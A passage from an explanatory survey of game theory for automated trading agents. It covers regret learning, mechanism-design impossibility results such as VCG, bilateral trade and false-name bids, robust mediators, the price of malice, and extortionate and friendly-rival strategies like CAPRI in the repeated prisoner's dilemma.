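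Even two willing copies need time to find a fair solution if they don't know the payoffs in advance. In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm whose shortfall from the egalitarian solution again grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. A tiny error in estimating the payoffs can change the fair result from 1/2 and 1 to just over 1/2 each, so one player loses almost half its payoff.

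### Partners an agent can learn from

In the example of the two purchasing agents with different data formats, the learner's problem would be easy if it knew that any partner able to switch would do so within 50 rounds. It could try the new format once for 50 rounds to find out whether its partner can switch, and would lose at most 50 points compared with staying on the old format.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions that make learning possible more generally. It compares a learner's payoff with what the best alternative strategy would have earned, counting how the other players would have reacted to it. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have no lasting regret, although their external regret, which ignores those reactions, keeps growing. The paper proves that no algorithm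 can keep regret low under the new measure against every opponent and every alternative. Keeping it low requires that the opponents have imperfect memories, and that the alternative strategy also has an imperfect memory and changes only slowly.

An opponent who remembers only the last few rounds can still punish a mistake forever, because recent moves can carry information about older ones. Grim trigger, for example, needs to remember only one round. It defects whenever either player defected in the round before, so after one defection it never cooperates again. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older rounds fades exponentially. Under their definition, a partner who ever cooperates must have some chance of cooperating after any history, so no mistake can permanently rule out cooperation.

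A partner can also be too forgiving to make cooperation worthwhile. For two players, one of the efficient methods in the paper requires that the partner's probability of taking any action after one history be at least seven-eighths of its probability after any other. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the learner's immediate payoff by at least 1. It raises such a partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 1/15, which adds less than 0.3 to the learner's expected payoff, and the later effects are smaller still, so the learner does better to defect. Another method in the paper allows much stronger reactions, including those of a tit-for-tat player who sometimes moves at random, but it requires a memory of fixed length, a minimum probability for every action, and opponents who change their strategies slowly.

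Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally to the learner's behaviour. This would rule out the partner in the data-format example who demands ever longer trials, since that partner loses as much from the delay as the learner does. But it would still allow bullies, because daring every time is a rational response to a learner that will yield.

Designers who can agree in advance need to assume less about each other. Brown and colleagues prove that two learners can follow an agreed schedule towards any outcome compatible with their regret guarantees, with each switching to ordinary no-regret learning if the other departs from the schedule too often. Two friends in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky could alternate between the concerts and average 1.5 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only outcome compatible with low external regret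 for both players, so they would have to give up that guarantee to cooperate.

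## What the designer of the rules can guarantee

Agreed schedules, mediators and contracts work best when whoever writes the rules knows what the players want. But the operator of a marketplace for purchasing agents doesn't know what a delivery slot is worth to each company, whether two accounts belong to the same company, or whether someone has joined only to cause trouble. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a good outcome even when the designer lacks such information. Its best-known theorems are impossibility results, and each depends on exact conditions.

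### Paying for honest reports

Suppose three companies must choose whether to put a joint warehouse in the north or the south. North is worth 6 more than south to company A and 3 more to company B, while south is worth 7 more than north to company C. North is the efficient choice, meaning the one with the higher total value. But the operator can learn these figures only from the companies, and each company could gain by exaggerating.

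Payments can remove the temptation. The operator chooses the warehouse with the higher reported total and charges each company for the loss its report causes the others. Without A, the operator would choose south and the other two would together be 4 better off, so A pays 4. Without B, A and C would together be 1 better off, so B pays 1. C did not change the decision, so it pays nothing. A company's report now affects its own payment only by changing the decision, so it does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. A rule with this property is called strategyproof.

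The operator collects 5, and that money has to leave the group. If the operator shared it equally, C would get 1.67, and could get more by claiming that south is worth 8.9 more to it than north. North would still win, but A and B would pay 8.8 between them, and C's refund would rise to 2.93.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that if participants may attach any values to the options, no strategyproof rule can always choose the efficient option and balance its budget, meaning that payments add up to zero. Their theorem assumes quasi-linear preferences, which means a participant's payoff is the value they place on the chosen option minus any payment they make.

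*Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) studies rules that don't randomise and that treat all options alike, with values from a bounded range. Any such rule that is strategyproof and balanced must ignore at least one participant's report when it makes the choice. That participant can then receive what the others pay without gaining a reason to misreport. If the warehouse rule ignores A, for example, B and C settle on south, C pays A 3, and the three companies together lose 2 in value compared with north.

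Ignoring one report matters less in a large group. Nath and Sandholm prove that under the best such rule, the worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of participants.

A designer can also settle for less than strategyproofness. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found rules that are both efficient and balanced if honesty only has to be best on average, assuming the others are honest and everyone knows how likely each possible value is. But *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) points out that some participants may expect to do worse under these rules than with no deal at all. Such participants are exploited in the most basic sense, because they could have guaranteed themselves more by staying out.

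### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that efficient trade can be impossible to guarantee when participants are free to stay out. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each knows only their own value for it. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each has a positive probability density over some interval, and that the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral, have quasi-linear preferences and will refuse to take part if they expect to lose. Under these conditions, no rule that makes honesty an equilibrium and uses no outside money can bring about trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

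Rules that let traders lie do no better. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, a coordinator could ask both traders for their true values and then make the moves they would have made in that equilibrium. The outcomes would be the same, and neither trader would have a reason to lie to the coordinator. This result, called the revelation principle, extends the theorem to every bargaining procedure.

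Suppose that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher than the seller's half the time, and the difference in those cases averages 1/3, so the average gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. A buyer with value b would then trade with probability b. A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value and keep the difference whenever trade occurs. To prevent this, the rule must leave a buyer with value b an expected gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason. The buyer and seller must therefore receive at least 1/3 between them on average, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least the missing 1/6.

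The best rule without a subsidy allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6.

A simple bargaining procedure can achieve this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with value 0.3 then asks for 0.45, and a buyer with value 0.5 offers about 0.42. They could have gained 0.2 between them, but they fail to trade because each was trying to get a better price. Neither falls below their security level.

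The same procedure also has an equilibrium with no trade, in which sellers always ask for 1 and buyers always offer 0. A fixed price of 1/2 avoids this because each trader can decide whether to accept it without predicting what the other will do. The table compares the rules for the uniform case.

| Rule | Trade takes place when | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, with a subsidy of 1/6 | b is above s | 1/6 | 100% |
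| Midpoint of two named prices | b is at least s + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | b is at least 1/2 and s at most 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller names a price, buyer accepts or refuses | b is at least (1 + s)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

When the seller names the price, the seller gets two-thirds of the gain. Tossing a coin to decide who names the price makes the split equal on average.

Other distributions can be much less favourable. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule always achieves at least half of the possible gain, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Researchers previously knew only that the worst case lay between about 32% and 74%. The best rule is often complicated and depends on the exact distributions. The designer doesn't need to know the distributions to use the coin toss for who names the price, and *A Geometric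 Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) gives a simple proof that it secures at least a quarter of the possible gain. A more intricate proof raises that guarantee to about 32%.

The losses look smaller if one also counts the value of objects that stay with their sellers. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that the best rule always achieves about 89% of the optimum by that measure.

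The theorem can fail when its conditions are not met. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example, and add that full efficiency becomes impossible again once all the values in between have even a small probability. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption of quasi-linear preferences and find that efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information. They also cite earlier papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

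Setting the price from outside solves the problem for a single object, if efficiency requires only the trades that both sides want at that price. The problem returns when there are several possible deals. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2018) considers two agents with M possible deals, each of which may suit both agents, one or neither. If the rule allows no further payments and must make honesty best whatever the other agent reports, it cannot guarantee more than 1/M of the best joint gain. Picking a deal at random and letting either agent refuse it guarantees that much. Two purchasing agents with ten possible delivery dates could therefore be guaranteed only a tenth of the joint gain from the best date.

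Voting has a similar weakness. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) describes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that every voting rule for three or more alternatives either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences. The theorem also applies to votes on which mediator or contract to adopt.

### False names and collusion

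Economists call the payment rule from the warehouse example the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. A VCG auction allocates the goods to maximize the total value bidders report, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because that winner takes part. With a single good, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a bidder who offers 10 against a highest losing bid of 8 pays 8. A different bid could change whether this bidder wins, but not the price it pays if it does. The budget is not a problem here because the seller keeps the money.

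Auctions of several goods can also accept bids for packages, since a company may need two delivery slots on the same day and have no use for just one. Suppose one bidder bids 10 for a pair of goods and nothing for either alone, and a second bidder values the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 6.

The other bidder can instead register under two names and bid 10 for one good under each. These bids total 20, so both names win. To set the first name's payment, the auctioneer calculates what everyone else could have had without it, which is 10, either from the rival taking the pair or from the second name taking one good. With the first name present, the second name still gets its 10, so the others lose nothing and the first name pays nothing. The same calculation applies to the second name, so the bidder gets goods worth 6 for free.

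The seller loses the 6 that the rival would have paid, and the rival loses a gain of 4. The total value of the allocation falls from 10 to 6. The rival does not fall below its security level, because an honest bidder in a VCG auction never pays more than its bid. The seller falls below its own security level if the goods were worth anything to keep. No one can detect the fraud from the bids alone, since two real companies that each valued one good at 10 would make the same bids and also pay nothing.

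Two companies that each value one good at 3 can carry out the same plan by colluding, but they have to trust each other, whereas a single bidder using two names controls both bids. If one company bids 10 as agreed and the other bids only 3, both still win, but the one that kept the agreement pays 7 for a good worth 3.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that no other payment rule can repair this. They call an auction false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a bidder's best strategy whatever the others do, and they show that no auction for combinations of goods is both false-name-proof and always efficient.

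The proof changes who competes with the rival. Suppose the rival still bids 10 for the pair, and two other bidders each value one good at 9. Efficiency requires those two to win. Either could have claimed a value just above 1 and still won, because the other's 9 makes up the rest. A rule that rewards honesty can therefore charge each of them only about 1.

If one bidder who values each good at 9 replaces those two, that bidder could register twice and pay about 2 in total, so the rule can't charge more than that under one name. If the bidder is instead the earlier one who values the pair at 6, efficiency requires the rival to win. But this bidder can get the pair for about 2 by claiming to value it at 18, so honesty is not the best strategy. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is false-name-proof.

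The argument works only if some bidder, like the rival, values the goods more together than apart. If the rival valued each good at 5 on its own, the two false names would have to pay 5 each, or 10 for goods worth 6. Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG auctions are safe against false names if an additional bidder always adds less value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds, for example, when the goods are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Ausubel and Milgrom find that when all bidders regard the goods as substitutes, losing bidders can't profit from collusion either. But if even one bidder doesn't regard them as substitutes, both false names and collusion can be profitable for some values of the other bidders.

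A designer with a single good to allocate can achieve both honesty and efficiency, but little else. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that always allocate the good, treat participants alike, charge nothing to anyone who has no use for it, make honesty the best strategy and give nobody a reason to add fake participants, called "Sybils". The only such rule is the second-price auction in which tied bidders have equal chances of winning.

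This is a serious restriction for a designer who cares about fair shares. A concert organiser who wants fans with little money to have a chance at a ticket might hold a free lottery. With five entrants, each has a 20% chance, but one who also enters under a second name has two chances in six, or about 33%. Pan and colleagues note that ticket resellers use fake buyers in this way to get around purchase limits.

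Other rules become possible if the designer drops one of the requirements. If the good may sometimes go to nobody, the designer can set a reserve price. Pan and colleagues also describe a lottery in which every additional name halves the chance that anyone gets the good. Entering a second name then lowers a participant's overall chance of winning, but with five honest participants the good is allocated only one time in 32. A less wasteful option is to require only that using Sybils doesn't benefit a bidder on average when everyone else is honest and uses a single name. That allows a lottery among all bidders who value the good above a certain amount.

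### Participants with hostile or unknown aims

Cheaters in these auctions want goods at a low price, so a designer can predict how they will behave. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019) contrasts such players with the adversaries of computer security, whose aims the designer usually does not know. A secure system should withstand these adversaries whatever they want.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, use a standard that covers both kinds of participant. An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if no group of up to k players can gain by abandoning it together, no matter what up to t other players do, and if those t players cannot make the rest worse off. An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

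Suppose seven hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and each gets 4 if they do. No group can gain by abandoning the hunt, because nobody can get more than 4. But one hostile hunter who goes after a hare leaves the other six with nothing. If all seven hunt hare instead, each gets 3, and no number of hostile hunters can hurt the rest. However, the seven could gain by switching to stag together.

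A trusted mediator can make robust outcomes easier to reach, but the players may not have anyone they all trust. Abraham and colleagues determine when the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. In the table, "approximate" means that a player may still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

| Number of players | Minimum for k = t = 1 | Further requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
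| More than 3k + 3t | 7 | None | Exact |
| More than 2k + 3t | 6 | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviation | Exact |
| More than 2k + 2t | 5 | A way to broadcast the same message to everyone | Approximate |
| More than k + 3t | 5 | Cryptography | Approximate |
| More than k + t | 3 | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate |

All of these results assume that nobody can intercept messages between two players. A punishment here is a way of playing that leaves everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t players refuse to join in. A public-key infrastructure reliably links each player to a digital key, so that others can check who wrote a message. Abraham and colleagues accept that the players must then trust this infrastructure instead of the mediator.

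The numbers are large because it is hard to tell who is lying. Computer scientists study this as the Byzantine agreement problem, in which soldiers, some of them traitors, must agree by messages whether to attack. Suppose Ann tells Bob to attack, and Carl tells Bob that Ann said to retreat. Either Ann or Carl is a traitor, but Bob can't tell which. With enough honest soldiers, their reports can settle the matter. Below each threshold in the table, there is at least one mediated outcome that messages cannot reproduce, though they may reproduce others.

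Two purchasing agents are too few to replace a mediator without cryptography, even if neither is hostile. The thresholds also assume that each name belongs to a different player. If a hostile participant controls two of the seven names in a group designed for k = t = 1, the group in effect faces t = 2 and would need ten members.

### What hostile participants cost

The price of malice measures how much damage hostile participants can do when a designer can't exclude them. It is the factor by which the price of anarchy grows when some players are hostile. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the social cost of the worst equilibrium to the lowest social cost a central planner could achieve. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer introduced the price of malice in 2006 for a game in which computer owners decide whether to protect themselves against a virus.

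*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) applies the idea to players who share resources, such as roads or servers, that become slower with use. Each player has some probability of being hostile, and hostile players try only to delay the others. If delays grow linearly with use, the price of anarchy is 2.5 without hostile players. With an average of five hostile players, Gairing bounds the corresponding ratio between 7 and 9, so the price of malice is between 2.8 and 3.6. It rises roughly in proportion to the expected number of hostile players.

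Fear of malice can also improve behaviour. One of Gairing's examples amounts to three companies that each own an A server and a B server. The delay on a server equals the number of companies using it. Each company can do its work on its own two servers or on three borrowed ones. Company 1 can borrow A2, B2 and B3, company 2 can borrow A3, B3 and B1, and company 3 can borrow A1, B1 and B2.

If every company uses its own servers, each has a total delay of 2. If all three borrow, each has one server to itself and shares the other two, for a delay of 5. A company that alone returned to its own servers would share its A server with one other company and its B server with two, so its delay would still be 2 + 3 = 5. No company gains by switching back alone, so the wasteful arrangement is an equilibrium.

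Now suppose each company is hostile with probability p, and a hostile company loads all six servers. When the others plan to borrow, a company expects a delay of 5 + 4p from borrowing but only 5 + p from using its own servers. A hostile company can add traffic to all three borrowed servers, but only to the A server of the company's own two, because both other companies already use the B server when they borrow. The wasteful equilibrium therefore disappears for any positive p, and every company that isn't hostile uses its own servers, with an expected delay of 2 + 4p. At p = 0.05, the expected delay in the worst equilibrium is 2.2, down from 5 without hostility.

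Hostile players help here only by making the bad equilibrium unstable. They don't improve on the good equilibrium, which had a cost of 2 without them. In the stag hunt, the same fear of hostile players pushes players towards hare, the worse equilibrium. So a designer can't assume that a little distrust will be useful without knowing which equilibrium it favours.

### Why these are separate impossibilities

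In all of these results, a good outcome depends on something that participants know about themselves and the designer doesn't, such as a value, a second account or a hostile aim. The theorems don't apply when nothing relevant is hidden. The mediator for the prisoner's dilemma could secure cooperation and protect against exploitation in all four senses because everyone's payoffs were public and each player had one identity.

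The theorems depend on different conditions, so together they don't prove that no rule can be both efficient and safe. A subsidy makes efficient trade possible between one buyer and one seller, but it doesn't stop people from using false names, and a subsidy for every registered trader would give people a reason to register twice. Verified identities protect a VCG auction against bidders with several accounts, but they don't stop a buyer and a seller from misstating what the object is worth to them, even if the two know each other well.

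Having more players reduces the loss from a balanced budget, brings markets closer to full efficiency and lets players do without a mediator. But the 3k + 3t threshold depends on the proportion of colluding and hostile players. If they make up a third of the group, enlarging the group at the same proportions won't meet the threshold. A marketplace where new accounts are free can't rely on numbers, because one hostile participant can open enough accounts to reach that third.

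## Generous tit-for-tat, extortion, and strategies that are both friendly and unbeatable

Two companies that trade with each other for years may have no operator, mediator or enforceable contract. Each purchasing agent can still respond to what the other did before, as tit-for-tat does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that is enough to sustain cooperation if nobody makes mistakes. But agents sometimes send wrong figures or miss deadlines. A strategy that copes with mistakes has to forgive some defections, so an exploiter can try to disguise deliberate defections as mistakes.

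### What forgiveness costs

If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move in every round, a single slip during mutual cooperation makes them take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. The next slip is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start a spell of mutual defection, which lasts until another slip makes them alternate again. In the long run, they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting together. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 2.25 instead of 3. Making slips rarer doesn't raise this average, because it lengthens all three kinds of spell in the same proportion.

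Generous tit-for-tat also cooperates after cooperation, but it forgives a defection with probability q. Two copies therefore return to mutual cooperation after a slip without needing another slip. If q is too large, however, a co-player can gain by defecting. A single defection against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the co-player cooperates in the next round, it expects 3q points instead of 3, because generous tit-for-tat cooperates only with probability q. The co-player doesn't gain from defecting as long as this loss, 3(1 − q), is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.

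Constant defection is less tempting. It yields 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is 1 + 4q. This exceeds 3 only if q is above 1/2. Murase and Baek give the general limit on q as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Here T is the payoff of a lone defector, R that of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection and S that of a lone cooperator.

At q = 1/3, two generous players who each slip in 1% of rounds average about 2.97. Against a constant defector, a generous player averages only 2/3, while the defector averages 7/3. The defector would have done better by cooperating, so generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy, meaning that it cooperates fully with its copy when slips are rare and never lets a co-player average more than 3. It is not a rival, because the defector outscores it, and it is not safe, because 2/3 is below the security level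 of 1. The generous player falls further behind a constant defector for as long as the game lasts, while tit-for-tat loses ground only in the first round.

A smaller q reduces this loss but makes mistakes more damaging. Against a constant defector, the generous player averages q points per round below its security level. After a slip, two generous players go through an average of 1/q rounds in which only one of them defects, and the pair loses 1 point in each. Lowering q from 1/3 to 1/10 therefore cuts the loss against a constant defector from 1/3 of a point per round to 1/10, but raises the average loss per slip from 3 points to 10.

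### How one player can tie the two payoffs together

Generous tit-for-tat depends only on the co-player's last move. A strategy that uses both players' last moves can have a different probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can choose these probabilities so that the two players' long-run payoffs obey a fixed linear relation, whatever the co-player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant because a determinant in their proof equals zero.

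*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes in a player's probability of cooperating must average zero. If the player makes each change proportional to some combination of the two payoffs in the last round, that combination must also average zero.

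In one of Press and Dyson's examples, a player's surplus is its payoff minus the security level of 1. In the column of changes, the starting probability of cooperating is 1 for a player who has just cooperated and 0 for one who has just defected.

| Last round | Probability of cooperating next | Change | Player's surplus minus three times the co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
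| Only the player cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change is 1/26 of the number to its right. Because the changes average zero, those numbers do too, so the player's average surplus is three times the co-player's.

Press and Dyson call this extortion. The co-player can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. It does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The co-player's payoff is above its security level but below a fair share. As the extortion factor rises, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the co-player's approaches 1, so the co-player has hardly any reason to cooperate. Those payoffs are close to the most lopsided equilibrium that the folk theorem allows.

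A co-player that adjusts its behaviour only to increase its own payoff will give in to an extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and all ten ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A co-player that understands the situation can refuse to give in, lowering both payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. This is futile if the extortioner will not revise its strategy. People don't always resist. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew they faced a computer.

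Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If each player's surplus must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so two copies of the strategy get 1 each. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case with a factor of 1, which gives both players the same surplus.

The same method can produce generosity. Suppose a player always cooperates after any round in which the co-player cooperated, cooperates with probability 1/8 after cooperating alone, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. By a formula in *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015), this player's average payoff always falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by twice as much as its co-player's. Against a constant defector, the player averages 7/9 and the defector 17/9, which are 20/9 and 10/9 less than each would get from mutual cooperation.

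A player can even fix its co-player's average payoff. Cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, holds that payoff at exactly 2 whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson show that a player can choose probabilities that fix it at any value from 1 to 3, but can't fix its own payoff.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund divide strategies more broadly into partners and rivals, and count generous zero-determinant strategies as partners and extortioners as rivals. Both properties hold even against a co-player with a longer memory or no interest in its own payoff.

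Both properties are fairly easy to check. To check whether a cooperative strategy with one round of memory is a partner, Hilbe and colleagues need to test it against only two opponents. One always defects, and the other defects in the first round and after mutual cooperation but otherwise cooperates. For generous tit-for-tat, these tests give the same limits on forgiveness as before, 1/2 and 1/3.

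The table gives long-run averages when slips are rare. Win-stay, lose-shift, another well-known strategy, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1.

| Strategy | With its own copy | Against a constant defector | The defector's average | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | Rival |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rival |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 | Partner |
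| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 3 | 7/9 | 17/9 | Partner |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 1/2 | 3 | Partner |

The partners in the table score 3 against copies of themselves but less than the security level against a defector. The rivals are safe, but mistakes or mutual extortion disrupt cooperation when they play copies of themselves.

Strategies that remember only one round and don't randomise can't avoid this conflict. A rival must defect after mutual defection and after cooperating alone, or a constant defector would outscore it. To cooperate with its copy, it must cooperate after mutual cooperation. The only remaining choice is what to do after defecting alone. If it cooperates, it is tit-for-tat, which averages 2.25 per round with its copy. If it defects, it is grim trigger, and after a slip two such players each earn 1 per round until both slip in the same round.

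Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives no advantage against an opponent who remembers one round, because some strategy with one round of memory would have produced the same payoffs. But Murase and Baek point out that a longer memory can still change how a strategy does against a copy of itself, which is where tit-for-tat fails.

### Searching every strategy with up to three rounds of memory

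Murase and Baek looked for strategies that are both partners and rivals when players occasionally make a move by mistake, and called them friendly rivals. They considered only strategies that don't randomise. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player who remembers m rounds can face 4^m histories and must choose one of two moves for each.

The search looked for strategies that met two conditions. First, two copies of the strategy must cooperate almost all the time as slips become rare. Second, when neither player slips, no co-player may outscore the strategy in the long run, whatever happened at the start. Murase and Baek could check these conditions for each strategy without playing all the strategies against each other.

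| Rounds remembered | Number of strategies | Friendly rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 7.0 × 10^12 |

With two rounds of memory, 7,639 strategies meet the condition on cooperation and 2,144 meet the condition on safety, but only eight meet both. With three rounds, about seven trillion strategies meet both, but that is only about one in 2.6 million.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a friendly rival protects against exploitation in all four senses because no co-player can outscore it. Murase and Baek add that a player can safely announce such a strategy. Announcing it would even help, since a co-player who knows the strategy can do no better than adopt it.

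### How CAPRI handles mistakes and exploiters

Murase and Baek picked out one friendly rival that people can describe in words. Its name, CAPRI, comes from the initial letters of its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both players cooperated in the last three rounds.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish a co-player who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
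4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The first four rules call for cooperation after only 14 of the 64 possible histories, so CAPRI defects after the other 50.

Suppose Alice and Bob both use CAPRI and have been cooperating, and Bob defects by mistake. He gets 5 in that round and Alice gets 0. In the next round Alice defects to punish him and Bob cooperates, so she gets 5 and he gets 0. Both then cooperate again. Each has earned 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. No friendly rival can recover faster, because Alice has to defect at least once to make up for her loss. The best-known friendly rival with two rounds of memory mostly plays tit-for-tat but does the opposite for a while after its own mistakes. It takes one round longer than CAPRI to recover, and each player loses 3 points instead of 1.

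Now suppose Bob is an exploiter who pretends to make honest mistakes. He defects, accepts the punishment, and defects again as soon as Alice cooperates. Alice's replies follow from the full table of CAPRI's moves that Murase and Baek give.

| Round | Alice (CAPRI) | Bob | Bob's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 |
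| 4 | Defects | Defects | 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Defects | 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 |

After round 3, the history fits none of the first four rules, so Alice defects. Bob can regain her cooperation only by cooperating while she defects, which loses him the 5 points he had gained. If he keeps repeating rounds 4 to 7, both average 1.75 points per round, whereas he would have averaged 3 by cooperating.

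With only two rounds of memory, Alice could not use these rules safely. After round 3, she would remember only that she defected while Bob cooperated, and that Bob then defected while she cooperated. She would remember the same two rounds if she had defected by mistake and Bob had punished her, so she would cooperate. Bob could then cooperate once and repeat the cycle, averaging 3.25 per round to her 2. If she remembers three rounds, she knows that Bob defected first.

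CAPRI is less friendly to partners that follow other rules. If Alice plays CAPRI and defects by mistake against an agent that always cooperates, the punishment she expects doesn't come. The history no longer fits her rules for cooperation, so she keeps defecting, and only a further combination of mistakes can stop her. As mistakes become rare, her average payoff approaches 5 and her partner's approaches 0. This exploits the overly forgiving partner in every sense, but Murase and Baek regard it as an advantage because unconditional cooperators in an evolving population could otherwise multiply by chance and make room for defectors.

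Tit-for-tat also fares poorly with CAPRI. When a tit-for-tat player slips, CAPRI punishes it once, but tit-for-tat copies the punishment instead of accepting it. According to CAPRI's table of moves, both then defect until the CAPRI player cooperates by mistake. If both slip equally often, they spend half their time defecting and average about 2 each, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players average. CAPRI thus guarantees full cooperation with copies of itself, but not with every partner willing to cooperate.

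### CAPRI in simulated populations

Murase and Baek tested whether CAPRI would spread in a population whose members copy successful players. They used the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player b points. In the standard setting, there were 50 players, b was 3, and players made a mistake in one round in 1,000. Ten million new strategies appeared one at a time, and each either died out or took over. Most of them reacted only to the co-player's last move, cooperating with probabilities set in steps of 0.1.

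Without CAPRI, rivals did better when the population was small, the benefit was low or slips were frequent, and partners did better otherwise. When 1% of new strategies were CAPRI, it dominated under almost the whole range of conditions. When slips occurred once in 100,000 rounds, the partner strategies together were more common than CAPRI, but no single partner strategy was. CAPRI also did better than the friendly rival with two rounds of memory when both were available.

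A proof also supports this result. If everyone in a population plays the same friendly rival, a newcomer can't outscore the players it meets or earn more from them than they earn from each other. In a population of N, its chance of taking over is therefore at most 1/N, the chance it would have by luck alone. This holds for any population size, whereas partners generally need a large population for the same protection and rivals need a small one.

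In these simulations, though, almost all of CAPRI's competitors had shorter memories, and CAPRI appeared far more often than it would have in a random search. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) removed both advantages by drawing new strategies at random from all those with up to three rounds of memory. In a single mixed population, friendly rivals played only a minor part, because being either a partner or a rival was usually enough.

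The result changed when they divided the population into groups. Players met only members of their own group but occasionally copied someone from another. A strategy spreads within a small group if others can't outscore it, and between groups if its users earn a lot together. Friendly rivals meet both conditions. They became dominant, and cooperation was close to the maximum even when the benefit of cooperating was too low to sustain it in a mixed population.

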